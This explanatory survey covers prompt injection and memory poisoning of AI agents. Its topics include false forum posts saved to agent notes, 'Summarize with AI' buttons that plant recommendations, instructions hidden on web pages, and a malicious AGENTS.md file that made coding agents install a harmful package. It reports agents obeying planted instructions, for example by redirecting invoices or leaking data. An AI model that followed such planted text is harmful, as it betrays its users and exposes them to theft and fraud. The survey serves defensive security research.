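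Access to search made little difference overall, but the effect varied by field. With the five personas pooled, the rate fell from 38% to 27% for academic references and from 55% to 52% for software. In finance it rose from 48% to 55%, probably by chance. Search could hardly have helped there, since the services were fictional. The software result is more worrying because public advisories described the security holes, one of them since 2022. The agents could choose whether to search. According to Zhang and colleagues, some didn't, and others searched but still relied on the forum.

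*Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026) found that searching made ten agents' final answers more resistant to false claims but did not make the agents better at recognising bad evidence. They recognised it less often when it was plausible and other pages backed it up. Prompting the agents to be careful led to more checking, but agents that had already adopted a false claim rarely dropped it after checking.

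### From the session into saved notes

The second study tested whether a claim could affect the agent's answer in a later session. It used only the most persuasive threads, in which a moderator posted the claim and everyone agreed. The agent read a thread in the background, then did some unrelated tasks for the user. The user then asked it, with varying insistence, to save its notes. In a new session, the user asked the question from the scenario without mentioning the forum, so the claim could affect the answer only through the saved notes.

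| User's request | Claim saved | Misled, without search | Misled, with search | Saved claims that misled, without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | |
| Casual hint to note anything interesting | 26.7% | 17.8% | 11.1% | 67% |
| Polite request to save what the agent had learned | 40.0% | 24.4% | 11.1% | 61% |
| Instruction to save everything important | 64.4% | 42.2% | 22.2% | 66% |
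| Request to review the whole session and save useful findings | 91.1% | 75.6% | 42.2% | 83% |

The last column is the third divided by the second. At the strongest request, about five in six saved claims later misled the agent.

None of these requests mentioned the forum. A user who asks an agent to review the day's session probably means their own conversation, but the agent's record of the session also includes what it read in the background. The agent carried out the request correctly, but the user had no way of knowing that the request covered this background material.

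In the baseline runs, where the user didn't ask the agents to save anything, they saved none of the claims and gave none of the bad advice, so the errors in the other rows very probably came from the notes. An agent may still be at risk if its user never makes such a request, because some configurations of OpenClaw also save notes automatically, and CoPaw, a related agent, writes to memory more readily. The study varied only the user's request, so it didn't measure how often agents save notes automatically over weeks of use.

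### Losing the source and gaining confidence

When agents could not search, their saved notes misled them more often than the original threads had. The claims succeeded in 47.2% of runs when the thread was still in context, and in 75.6% when the agent had only the notes it had saved after the strongest request to do so. Both studies used the same agents, scenarios and social signals. The rate rose in all three fields, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

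A plausible explanation is that the claim lost its source when it was saved to memory. An agent with the thread in its context can see that the claim came from a forum, but a note may present it as established fact. The wording of the request may also have contributed. The user asked for useful findings, so a later session could take a note's presence as a sign that someone had judged it useful.

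With search, the rates were about the same, at 44.4% with the thread in context and 42.2% with the notes. An agent that has just read several people agreeing may be less likely to check the claim than one that has only a note. The finance scenarios fit this explanation, since search did not help at all in the first study but cut the rate from 73.3% to 20.0% in the second. Search could not have found the truth about services that don't exist, so perhaps finding nothing was enough to make the agent rely less on its note.

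Lin and colleagues point out that people, too, can remember a claim while misremembering where it came from. Psychologists have found that a claim from an unreliable source can keep influencing people after they forget the source. An agent's note, however, lacks a source because nothing in the process required the agent to record one, and that is easier to correct than human memory.

Recording the source may not be enough, though. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, which use a language model to turn conversations into stored facts. In the tests, both always rewrote a tentative remark about someone's access rights as a firm statement, while a simpler store that kept the original words never did. Kwon then gave five models a false note about a person's access rights and had them decide on that person's requests. Every model wrongly granted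 81% of the requests when the note was a plain statement, and between 0% and 40% when it was hedged.

Attributing the plain statement to a user made almost no difference for four of the models. Kwon concludes that agents respond to confidence rather than the source, but Haiku 4.5, the model in the MissClaw agents, was an exception. It granted only 47% of the requests when the note named a user as its source. Keeping the source in the notes might therefore have helped those agents somewhat, but would probably have done less for agents on other models.

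The problem also arises without an attacker. In another of Kwon's tests, a remark about someone's access rights had become outdated, but the memory product never received the correction. The agent then wrongly granted 69% of the requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem.

### One false post among twenty

In the first two studies, the researchers directed the agent to the false thread. In the third, the agent browsed a community with 20 posts, only one of them false, and harmless posts kept arriving. OpenClaw's default settings also trimmed older tool results from the context. The procedure was otherwise the same as in the second study.

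| User's request | Claim saved | Misled, without search | Misled, with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Casual hint | 8.9% | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| Polite request | 17.8% | 11.1% | 4.4% |
| Instruction to save everything important | 13.3% | 6.7% | 4.4% |
| Request to review the whole session | 28.9% | 17.8% | 11.1% |

When the request was strongest, the agents saved less than a third as many false claims as in the second study, and fewer than a quarter as many runs ended in bad advice. So the other posts protected the agents considerably, though nobody had designed them as a defence. The protection was weakest in finance, where the agents saved the claim in 60% of runs, compared with 13.3% in each of the other fields.

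Most of the drop came from agents saving fewer claims. Of the claims that agents saved at the strongest request, about 62% later misled them, compared with 83% in the second study. Zhang and colleagues conclude that saved claims affected behaviour less reliably in the third study, but the evidence is thin. The percentages fit 45 runs per condition, so the comparison is between 8 of 13 saved claims and 34 of 41. Combining all levels of request gives 18 of 31 (58%) and 72 of 100, and both differences could be due to chance.

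The third study is closer to real use than the first two, but its conditions still favour the attacker. A moderator backed the false thread, nobody disputed it, the agent browsed the right community, and the user later asked about the subject of the claim. On a live network, few of the agents' owners would ever ask about it. Suppose that 10,000 agents browse the community under the study's worst-case conditions, and that one owner in a hundred later asks about the software in question. At a rate of 17.8%, about 18 of those owners would get bad advice. That would hardly be worth an attacker's effort if the software were rarely used, but it could be if the advice left 18 companies with a known hole in their login systems.

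### Small samples, an old version and newer models

Each condition had only 45 runs, so even the main figures are imprecise. The 95% interval is about 61% to 86% for the 75.6% in the second study, and 9% to 31% for the 17.8% in the third. Results for a single field rest on 15 runs, so one run changes them by 6.7 percentage points. The small number of runs probably explains why agents in the third study saved fewer claims when the user gave a direct instruction than when the user asked politely. The 45 runs are also consistent with one attempt for each combination of five personas and nine scenarios. More attempts would narrow the intervals but would not show whether other false claims work as well as these nine.

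The posts were fixed in advance, and an attacker who tailored the claims to an agent's public activity might succeed more often. But the second and third studies used only the most persuasive kind of thread, so their rates are probably higher than an ordinary false post would produce.

The agents ran on the 24 January 2026 version of OpenClaw, whose developers have since changed how heartbeats work. A February change titled *fix(heartbeat): prune transcript for HEARTBEAT_OK turns* cut the session's record back to its earlier length whenever a heartbeat ended with nothing to report. Code from April (OpenClaw, 2026) instead keeps these exchanges in the record but filters them out when it builds the model's context. George Zhang's *Heartbeat* (2026), a code change of 14 March, added the option to start a fresh session for each heartbeat, which reduces a run from about 100,000 tokens to between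 2,000 and 5,000.

These changes probably block the least visible route in the experiment, in which the agent reads a thread, reports nothing and still has the thread in its context when the user asks a question. How much they would lower the measured rates depends on how many heartbeats ended without a report. Zhang and colleagues argue that the February change doesn't remove the underlying risk, because background reading still takes place in the user's session. They are right, because a heartbeat that reports something stays in the context, and an agent can write a note before the heartbeat ends. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* describes a newer version in which ordinary scheduled jobs replace the heartbeat, but the default job still runs in the agent's main conversation and isolation is still optional.

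Zhang and colleagues suggest four defenses, none of which they tested: running background work in separate sessions, recording the source of each note, showing users heartbeat activity more clearly, and applying stricter checks before an agent relies on such notes for sensitive tasks. A separate session would keep the thread out of the user's conversation, but an agent that saved the claim during a heartbeat could still load it later from the shared memory files.

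No one seems to have repeated the experiment on newer models. The nearest follow-up is *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, by the same group (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). They often succeeded in planting false memories in agents on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but they used emails with hidden instructions. *After the Attacker Leaves* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also used hidden instructions, and found that these two models saved relatively few of them in long-term memory but later acted on every one they had saved. False claims are harder for a safety-trained model to recognise as an attack than instructions are, so these results are a poor guide to how today's agents would respond to the threads in MissClaw.

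## Instructions planted on websites and in project files

In the MissClaw experiment, agents saved false claims only when the user asked them to save something. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that ordinary businesses that wanted to be recommended had put such a request into the "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Besides requesting a summary, the buttons' links instructed visitors' assistants to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft calls this practice AI Recommendation Poisoning. The links targeted assistants including Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok.

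### From a button to a later recommendation

Most major assistants accept web links that contain a ready-written prompt. These links are usually harmless and let people share useful questions. A summary button is one such link. When a visitor clicks it, their own assistant opens with a request to summarise the page. In the cases Microsoft found, the request also asked the assistant to remember the company behind the page, for example as an authority on its subject.

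If the assistant complies, it writes the summary and saves an entry about the company in its persistent memory. That entry can influence later conversations as a real user preference would. Microsoft gives the example of a fictional finance director who clicks a button on a blog post and, weeks later, asks the assistant to compare cloud providers. The assistant strongly recommends the company from the blog, and the director, who has forgotten the button, signs a contract worth millions.

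A user can spot the extra request by hovering over the button, which shows the full link. In Microsoft's illustration, the prompt also appears in the assistant's input field. But Microsoft says these prompts run automatically after the click, which would leave little time to read them.

Strictly speaking, this differs from indirect prompt injection, in which an agent finds an instruction in outside content. Here the instruction arrives as the user's own message, which an assistant is supposed to obey. Even a model that perfectly separated its user's instructions from other text would still save the entry. But the program around the model can detect that the text came from a link, so the assistant's maker could have it ask the user before saving anything a link requests.

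### Fifty prompts in 60 days

Microsoft's researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic. They found 50 distinct prompts (elsewhere they write "over 50") aimed at assistants' memory, from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health, legal services and recipe sites. One of the companies sold security products. The most aggressive prompts put whole passages of advertising into the assistant's memory.

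The researchers counted distinct texts, and the same text could be behind a button on one page or on thousands. Microsoft does not say how many emails contained the links or how many people clicked them. It also does not say how many links it reviewed, so its figures don't show what share of summary buttons contain instructions to do more than summarize. The true number of companies is probably well above 31, because a button shows up in email traffic only if someone emails the link.

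The largest gap in the evidence is what happened after a click. Microsoft did not measure how often assistants complied, and says only that the results varied by assistant and over time. In its one demonstration, an assistant's memory listed a fictional website as a trusted source after a click. Microsoft has no evidence that the advice anyone later received changed. The finance director and the report's other victims, such as a business owner whose assistant plays down the risks of cryptocurrency, are imaginary.

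The MissClaw results give a rough idea of what summary links could do, since a strong enough request made those agents save most of the false claims. A summary link is even more specific, because it names what to save. But the MissClaw agents ran on a small model and wrote freely to text files, while a commercial assistant may filter what enters its memory. A note that a company is trustworthy is also vaguer than one that a certain software version is ready to use, so an assistant could keep it and still recommend a competitor with better reviews.

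### Protections in Copilot and other assistants

Microsoft lists four protections in Copilot and its Azure AI services: filters for known injection patterns, separation of the user's instructions from outside content, settings that show users what the assistant remembers, and monitoring for new attacks. It also says that in multiple cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. This is encouraging, but Microsoft gives no figures and does not say which protection was responsible. Separating instructions from content is unlikely to have been, because the link's text arrives as an instruction from the user. Filtering is also difficult, since people have good reasons to ask an assistant to remember a favourite source.

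The memory settings help only people who look at them. Microsoft advises users to check where a button leads, delete entries they don't recognise, and ask the assistant to explain any suspicious recommendation. Asking for an explanation is the weakest of these measures, because a model that recommends a product due to a saved note can usually give other plausible reasons for it. Microsoft also publishes search queries that companies can use to find such links in their email and chat messages.

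OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity do not seem to have commented publicly on the summary buttons. Gavish (2026), writing for Google's AI security team in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says that one cannot "solve" the wider problem of indirect prompt injection and move on. That article is about instructions in the emails and documents that Gemini reads, not about summary buttons.

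### Search engine optimisation or poisoning

Every case in Microsoft's count involved a real company rather than hackers or scammers. Microsoft traced the trend to free marketing tools. One of them, CiteMET, provides ready-made code for adding such buttons to a website, and some website plugins do the same. The tools' makers advertise them as a way to make AI assistants more likely to cite a site. Because a business can add a button by installing a plugin, some owners may never have read the prompt that their button sends.

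The buttons can reasonably be seen as another form of search engine optimisation (SEO), the practice of designing web pages so that they appear higher in search results. Businesses have always competed for the attention of whatever brings them customers. The summary is useful to the visitor, anyone who inspects the link can read the request, and the company may be a good source on its subject. Google's survey of instructions to AI systems on web pages, *AI threats in the wild* (April 2026), put those that promote a business in a category called SEO, separate from the malicious ones.

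Microsoft compares the practice to adware, software that shows people advertisements on their own computers without their informed consent. Like adware, a memory entry stays with the user after they leave the website. It is also harder to correct than a search ranking. A search engine that catches a site cheating can lower the site's position for everyone, but a memory entry is in one person's private account, where no competitor or researcher can see it. Search results also show rival companies together, while an assistant may name a single product as the best.

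Search Engine World's *Google Says Prompt Injection Moving From Theory Into Real Abuse* tells SEO professionals that content written for AI systems is now an "attack surface", because reviews, comments and hidden text on a client's site can all contain instructions. Microsoft raises a similar concern about the buttons. An assistant that has learned to trust a site might also trust strangers' comments there, although nobody seems to have tested this.

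Microsoft has the better argument, mainly because the visitor asked for a summary and also got a lasting change to their assistant. A separate, clearly labelled button for saving the site as a preferred source would be hard to object to. But the word "poisoning" suggests more harm than anyone has measured.

### How many web pages contain instructions for AI

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest count so far of instructions planted on web pages. The researchers searched 1.2 billion pages from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. They reviewed the matches, many of which came from articles about prompt injection, and confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages.

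That is about one page in 124,000. The figure is a minimum, because the search missed unusual wording and other languages, and Common Crawl leaves out most social media. The search probably also missed most of Microsoft's summary buttons, because it looked for phrases that tell a model to drop its earlier instructions, and a request to remember a company doesn't need them. Still, planted instructions appear to be far rarer on ordinary websites than on Moltbook, where 10a Labs classed 1.48% of posts as malicious.

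The websites' operators had planted 80.6% of the instructions themselves. Another 17.6% were in material that other people had placed on a platform, such as job advertisements. Only 1.8% were in comments and similar contributions from users, although security researchers worry most about strangers planting text on honest sites.

To study what the instructions were for, Khodayari and colleagues added results from two search engines that index internet servers. This brought the total to 15,387 instructions on 2,042 sites. Some instructions had several purposes, so they appear in more than one row of the table.

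| Purpose | Instructions | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system or corrupt its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Expose visitors that are AI programs | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override earlier instructions, purpose unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Most of these instructions target companies that copy web content in bulk, and the site owners mainly want to spoil the copies or keep the copying programs away. About a tenth are commercial promotion, including 1,040 that promote content or products, 502 meant to secure positive reviews and 48 from job applicants seeking favorable results from screening software. Only 13 instructions were meant to steal data, though another 157, classified as disruption, contained commands that could do damage if an agent ran them.

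These instructions come from far fewer people than the totals suggest. A single template appears on 1,018 of the 2,042 sites, and one site seems to account for nearly all of the 542 demands for citation.

Many of the instructions had been online for a long time. Of the pages with an instruction in October 2025 that the researchers could also find in an archive from a year earlier, 65.8% already contained one then. This figure leaves out pages whose instructions were removed before October 2025. But about a third of the instructions in ordinary page elements had disappeared by January 2026, often because a job advertisement or other listing had expired.

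To test whether the instructions worked, the researchers also gave 13 models 100 of the affected pages in four formats and asked for a summary each time. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. Small models reading plain text did so most often, in 8.0% of runs, while the commercial models from companies such as OpenAI did so in 0.6%. Plain text is riskier because converting a page to it removes the signs that a passage was invisible. But the conversion normally also removes instructions in places such as code comments, so the rate among models that received an instruction may have been higher. In six runs, the model pointed out the planted instruction but still followed it.

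These low rates reflect today's planted instructions more than the models' safety, because 99% of the instructions just tell the model to abandon its task, the easiest kind to recognise. The models also had no tools, so the test could not show whether an agent would have taken a harmful action.

Google's survey used the same archive and found a similar mixture, including pranks, advice to AI summarisers, promotion and attempts to keep agents away. The few attempts to steal data or delete files looked like experiments by individual website owners. Google found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025 but does not publish the counts, so the increase could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300.

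### Injection tools for sale on criminal forums

Some planted instructions suggest more serious criminal interest. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments. Unit 42 had earlier found a scam page that asked the AI systems that review online advertisements to approve it. The attacker wanted to get past this automated check to reach human victims.

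In August 2026, Cybersecurity Dive reported that criminals were offering tools for indirect prompt injection on underground forums for $150 a month. The research, published in July by the email security company Proofpoint, describes tools for planting instructions in emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages. Proofpoint also documented a test in which a PDF was meant to make an agent find spreadsheets and send them out.

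People are building and advertising these techniques, and Proofpoint stresses that they are no longer hypothetical. But an advertisement is weak evidence that a product works, especially on a criminal forum, where sellers have good reason to exaggerate. Underhill (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, notes that several of the techniques were still experimental and that Proofpoint had not shown they were widely exploited. The number of buyers also seems unknown.

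The businesses in Microsoft's study and the sellers on these forums use related techniques for different purposes. A business wants a small, lasting advantage and loses little if most assistants ignore the request. A thief needs the agent to have the right access and to take a particular action, such as sending a file. This may be one reason promotion is already common on public websites while data theft is still rare. Another is that criminals have less reason to leave their instructions on pages that anyone can search.

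### A malicious AGENTS.md file in a Downloads folder

Developers write AGENTS.md files to tell coding agents how a project works, for example how to build and test it. The agent looks for the file in the folder where it starts and follows the instructions in it. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* that Cursor, OpenAI's Codex and other agents use the format. Since September 2026, Claude Code has also read the file when a project lacks Claude's own instruction file.

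On 22 October 2026, the security company Forever Security reported in *Markdown Is the New Executable* that its monitoring software had stopped a coding agent on a customer's computer from installing a software package already known to be malicious, before any of the attacker's code ran. The researchers traced the instruction to install it to a malicious AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder, where the agent had started.

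Nobody knows who wrote the file or how it got there. Forever Security points out that a web page can save a file to the Downloads folder without the visitor's approval, and it built such a page to show that the whole attack could work. The article's subtitle states that attackers are dropping these files from the web. That is plausible, but the only evidence is one file, which could also have come from an unpacked archive or another program.

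Forever Security ran the attacker's file with Codex in an isolated environment, and the agent fetched and ran the malicious package. The company also reproduced the attack on Claude Code. VPNLab.io's *AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code* (2026) gives Forever Security's success rate on Codex as more than 90%. By contrast, Khodayari and colleagues found that commercial models followed 0.6% of the instructions on web pages. The two tests differ in many ways, but much of the gap is probably because coding agents are designed to follow instructions in AGENTS.md, whereas a model can summarise a web page without following the instructions on it.

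Forever Security's exposure figures need more caution, partly because the company sells monitoring for AI agents, as Cornelißen notes. It reports that about half of its customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder, but its customers are companies, so one employee doing this once might be enough for a company to count. The article's opening summary instead describes this half as companies where employees use coding agents at all, and claims that every one of those employees who uses a browser is exposed. But according to the same article, the agent also has to start in a folder that contains the planted file.

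Forever Security argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows AGENTS.md is working as intended. But it also points out that operating systems once ran downloaded programs freely and now ask the user first. The two companies could likewise make their coding agents ask before following an instruction file they haven't seen before. Until then, users can keep agents out of Downloads and any other folder they don't control, and treat instruction files like code, as the security engineer Marc David (2026) advises in *AGENTS.md in Downloads*.

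A malicious file can also arrive with a project that a developer downloads on purpose. *OpenAI Codex injection in AGENTS.md* (Waizman, 2026) showed in July that Codex, when running without a human present, would carry out harmful instructions from a project's AGENTS.md before starting on the user's request. An attacker would need to get a change into a public project and wait for someone to use it. This may be the greater danger in the long run, since developers have to start their agents in project folders to get work done.

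README files, which introduce a project to human readers, pose a similar problem. In a study described in Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* (2026), rule-based scanners often flagged harmless README files because normal documentation is full of commands. AI classifiers raised fewer false alarms but still missed some malicious instructions. The researchers recommend that agents treat documentation as partly trusted and check more carefully when the requested action is more sensitive.

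Attackers can sometimes exploit honest instructions. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) discusses a case in which an instruction file from the software company Clerk told agents to install a package whose name was missing from the registry. Anyone could have registered the name and decided what those agents installed. A scanner would find nothing malicious in Clerk's file, but it could check whether the package exists and who owns it.

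## Tests of memory poisoning, including memory shared between users

A poisoned memory can affect an agent in every later task, whereas a malicious AGENTS.md file affects a coding agent only while it works in the folder containing it. The MissClaw experiment showed this with false forum posts, though it used one small model and asked a single question after each post. Several studies from 2026 compared memory systems, and one followed agents through dozens of tasks. Others examined memory shared by several people, where a note from one user can change what the agent does for another.

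### How one planted text reaches many sessions

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, describe an agent's memory with two operations. The agent works through a series of sessions, each with one task. When session t ends, the memory system updates its store:

M_t = U(M_{t−1}, τ_t)

M_{t−1} is the store as it was before the session. τ_t is the record of the session, including the user's request, the agent's actions, everything its tools returned and its final answer. U is whatever the system does to save this record, such as copying the text, summarising it, extracting facts from it or merging it with older notes.

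Before each session, the system searches the store for anything useful:

c_t = ρ(M_{t−1}, x_t)

Here x_t is the user's new request, ρ is the search, and c_t is the set of notes the search returns, often the few that most resemble the request. The agent then receives these notes together with the request.

An attacker's text enters through τ_t. For example, in session 3 the agent might open an email that falsely claims the user wants every invoice copied to a certain address. The email becomes part of τ_3, so U may save the claim in M_3 as a user preference. U builds each later memory from the previous one, so the note stays until something deletes or overwrites it. Whenever the user asks for an invoice, ρ may return the note. That single email might make an agent without memory leak one invoice, but it could make this agent leak all of them.

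The note can also lead to new poisoned notes. If the agent follows it in session 6, τ_6 records an invoice going to the attacker's address, and U may save that as an example of how this user handles invoices. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues call the survival of the original note "persistence" and the appearance of new ones "propagation". After propagation, deleting the original note no longer fixes the problem.

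Older attacks assumed more access than those in newer studies, which let the attacker change only something the agent reads during a session, such as an email. In AgentPoison (2024), the attacker wrote entries directly into the agent's memory store. In MINJA (2025), the attacker used the same agent as the victims and planted entries through ordinary requests.

### Four ways into memory

In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) identify four channels through which agents write to long-term memory. An agent may obey an explicit instruction to remember something. It may apply a standing rule in its system prompt, such as to save anything relevant. It may summarise a session that has grown too long or is ending. Some agents also turn a completed task into a reusable skill. An explicit instruction dictates what the agent saves, but in the other three channels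 the model decides, so the planted text need not contain a command.

The paper lists nine weaknesses that make these channels exploitable. Two are in the model, which cannot reliably separate instructions from data or keep track of which source a statement came from. Two are in the prompts, since the rules for saving are vague and the rules for summarising treat all sources alike. The other five are in the surrounding program:

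- Nothing checks a note before the program stores it.
- All sources share one context.
- Outside content can influence when the agent summarises.
- Nothing checks a new skill.
- An agent that refines its skills with use treats every step that ran without an error as proven, including a planted one.

Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a set of 3,240 attack cases in six classes. They ran it on OpenClaw and on Hermes, an agent from Nous Research that can write its own skills. In each case, the agent first did an ordinary task that involved the planted content, and a language model checked whether the attacker's message was in the agent's memory. The user then asked about a related subject in a new session, and the language model judged whether the message influenced the response.

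The paper's "attack success rate" measures only how often the agent saved the message. The table also gives the share of all cases in which the agent saved the message and later acted on it, calculated by multiplying the rates for the two steps.

| Planted content | OpenClaw: saved | OpenClaw: saved and acted on | Hermes: saved | Hermes: saved and acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction to remember | 18.3% | 8.1% | 42.7% | 36.8% |
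| Instruction that depends on a common reply by the user | 67.9% | 9.4% | 76.0% | 70.5% |
| One claim repeated many times | 45.1% | 5.1% | 85.2% | 59.5% |
| False fact | 8.3% | 0.5% | 64.5% | 27.2% |
| Invented record of a past success | 31.7% | 3.7% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| Task that leads to a harmful skill | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58.3% | 36.0% |
| Average | 34.3% | 5.3% | 66.7% | 42.7% |

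Attacks on Hermes were about eight times as likely to succeed from start to finish as attacks on OpenClaw. Dash and colleagues conclude that agents designed to save and recall more readily are easier to poison. Hermes has a looser rule for what to save, summarises sooner and puts its saved notes into the system prompt at the start of every session. They write that OpenClaw looks up its notes only when the agent decides to search them. But OpenClaw's long-term file loads without a search, so the danger may depend on which file a note ends up in.

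The conclusion is plausible, but the two agents differ in many ways, and both ran on one older open-weight model, GPT-OSS-120B. In the email, Slack and web tasks, the planted text arrived in a block labelled as untrusted outside data. Real email doesn't have this label, so rates in practice could be higher. The very low rate for false facts on OpenClaw does fit the baseline runs on MissClaw.

*Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) compared planted content waiting in the open session, in memory and in reusable skills, and found agents most vulnerable through skills. This makes sense because an agent follows a skill step by step but only consults a fact. In MPBench, however, the skill attack was no more successful than several others.

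### Poisoned emails in an office assistant

In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) tested an assistant that handles email and calendars. They adapted five memory systems to this job and ran each with four models. The assistant processed a simulated five-day work week, then received a poisoned email or calendar invitation. In one example, an email says that a colleague's address has changed. When the user later asks the assistant to write to that colleague, the message goes to the attacker. The researchers created 16 such scenarios and ran each five times.

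About 98% of the planted messages ended up in memory, and about 60% changed what the assistant did. Both figures depend heavily on the set-up. The assistant passed every incoming message to its memory automatically, so the 98% mainly shows that the messages survived summarising and fact extraction. The 60% applies when the user makes the request that the attacker anticipated. The memory store also held only a week of events, so the assistant had few other entries to retrieve instead of the planted message.

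The four models were Llama 3.1 8B, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini and the Flash version of DeepSeek-V4, none of them its maker's strongest. The design of the memory also affected the results. ExpeL, which saves examples of completed tasks rather than facts, had the lowest attack success rates, between 28% and 63% depending on the model. Torres and colleagues suggest that an agent treats an example as less authoritative than a fact. But ordinary prompt injections succeeded against ExpeL 92% of the time, while they almost always failed against three of the other systems, so resistance to one kind of attack doesn't reliably predict resistance to the other.

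### Results by memory system

MemoryDojo is the best test of memory poisoning over many tasks. It joins tasks in office work, travel, banking and Slack into 155 series of up to 60 sessions. It plants one instruction in a tool's result, usually in the first session, and the attacker does nothing more. The table shows the results for GPT-5.6-Luna on the 93 series that stayed within one field.

| Memory system | What it stores | Planted text saved | Later tasks in which the system retrieved it | Later tasks in which the agent obeyed it | Series in which the agent obeyed at least once |
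|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 45.7% |
| Memora | Facts linked to full episodes | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 38.7% |
| Letta | Layers of memory, one always in context | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 16.7% |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 14.5% |
| Graphiti | A graph of entities and their relations | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 24.7% |

Four of the five systems nearly always saved the planted text, so most of the difference between them comes from retrieval. Once the text was back in context, the agent obeyed it in 23% to 24% of tasks with those four systems and in 14% with Mem0. Multiplying how often the text returned to context by how often the agent then obeyed it gives the rates in the table, which are 89.8% × 23.4% = 21.0% for A-MEM and 33.4% × 23.2% = 7.8% for Graphiti. In one Graphiti run that the researchers inspected, the store contained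 the planted text word for word, but the search returned only short facts about relations and left it out, although nobody had designed it to do so as a defence.

The last two columns can differ, as they do for Letta. The agent obeyed the planted instruction in only one series in six, but in those series it apparently obeyed in most of the later tasks. Letta keeps part of its memory permanently in context, so the agent sees a planted instruction stored there without having to retrieve it by search.

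An agent in real use would have a much fuller memory, so the researchers put about 48 ordinary conversations in the store before 31 of the series began. The agent then obeyed the planted instructions in between 0% (Letta) and 5.3% (Memora) of later tasks. These runs seem to have used instructions tuned to each memory system, which had raised the highest rate in the main test from 21% to 46%, so the 5.3% should probably be compared with the 46%. Harmless posts similarly crowded out the false one in the third MissClaw study.

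But even when the rate per task is low, the chance that the agent obeys at least once grows with the number of tasks. These series had about 22 tasks on average, and with Memora the agent obeyed at least once in 45% of runs. A personal assistant that works for months would face many more tasks.

The same test, which covered more than two systems, supports the conclusion of Dash and colleagues. A-MEM and Memora were the best at answering questions about the user's old conversations, with 77% and 75% correct, and they also obeyed most often. Graphiti came third with 70% correct but obeyed in only 1.5% of later tasks, so the trade-off between recall and safety is not strict.

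### Injection filters and a stricter memory

Dash and colleagues tested four filters against prompt injection and found that they catch some of these attacks. DataFilter caught 23% of attacks and flagged 53% of harmless content, which makes it useless here. PromptArmor, which uses a large language model to look for injections, did best, catching 68% of attacks and flagging 1% of harmless content. It caught 84% of attacks with recognisable signs of manipulation but only 43% of those without. Retraining or adapting three of the filters for memory attacks helped little.

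Torres and colleagues found an even wider gap with PromptArmor, which they ran on an OpenAI model. It detected 85% of planted messages worded as orders, but only 6% of those worded as false statements of fact or polite requests. Dash and colleagues say that existing defences fail to cover memory poisoning. That overstates the failure of a filter that catches two attacks in three, but attackers can choose their wording, so the lower detection rates matter more.

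Torres and colleagues' defence, AM-Sentry, checks messages before the agent saves them and retrieved notes before they enter its context. In the strictest version, a model scores each message on seven points, including whether it could change the agent's behaviour, how trustworthy its source is and whether it contradicts other memories. Ordinary code turns the scores into a decision, and a second model then looks for signs that the message manipulated the first model.

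When both inspections were used, fewer than 12% of attacks succeeded on average with three of the models, and about 20% with Llama. The paper's conclusion that the strictest version "almost completely blocks" the attack is generous, since about one attack in nine may still succeed.

The loss of usefulness was small. With the A-MEM assistant, the accuracy of its answers, scored from 0 to 1, fell by 0.01 to 0.04 for most models, and it chose tools about as accurately as before. The test was fair because the simulated week included real changes to deadlines and contact details, which look much like false ones. Llama was the exception, rejecting many legitimate messages along with the malicious ones even under the loosest policy.

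AM-Sentry also needs extra model calls for each message and each search, which those accuracy scores don't reflect. The researchers chose its scoring weights by intuition and tested it only against attackers who did not know about it. An attacker who knew about it might write messages that score well.

### Why a company might share memory

Each of the attacks above reaches only one user's agent. A note planted in a shared memory store could reach the agents of everyone who uses the store. Dash and colleagues left shared stores out of their study, but companies have a reason to want them: once one employee's agent has worked out how to file an expense claim, other employees' agents can reuse the method.

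Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, measured this benefit with ShareMem, a system in which each agent keeps its user's preferences private but adds general lessons about how to do tasks to a shared pool. On recorded website tasks, sharing raised the proportion of correct steps by 2.4 to 4.1 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with agents that learned only from their own user. Gains on personal-service tasks averaged 1.8 points, and one model gained almost nothing on coding tasks.

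Sharing helped most when a user's agent had no relevant experience. On the website tasks, the gain was 4.1 points when the agent had never seen the site, 1.3 when its history covered about half of the tasks' sites, and roughly zero when its history covered nearly all of them.

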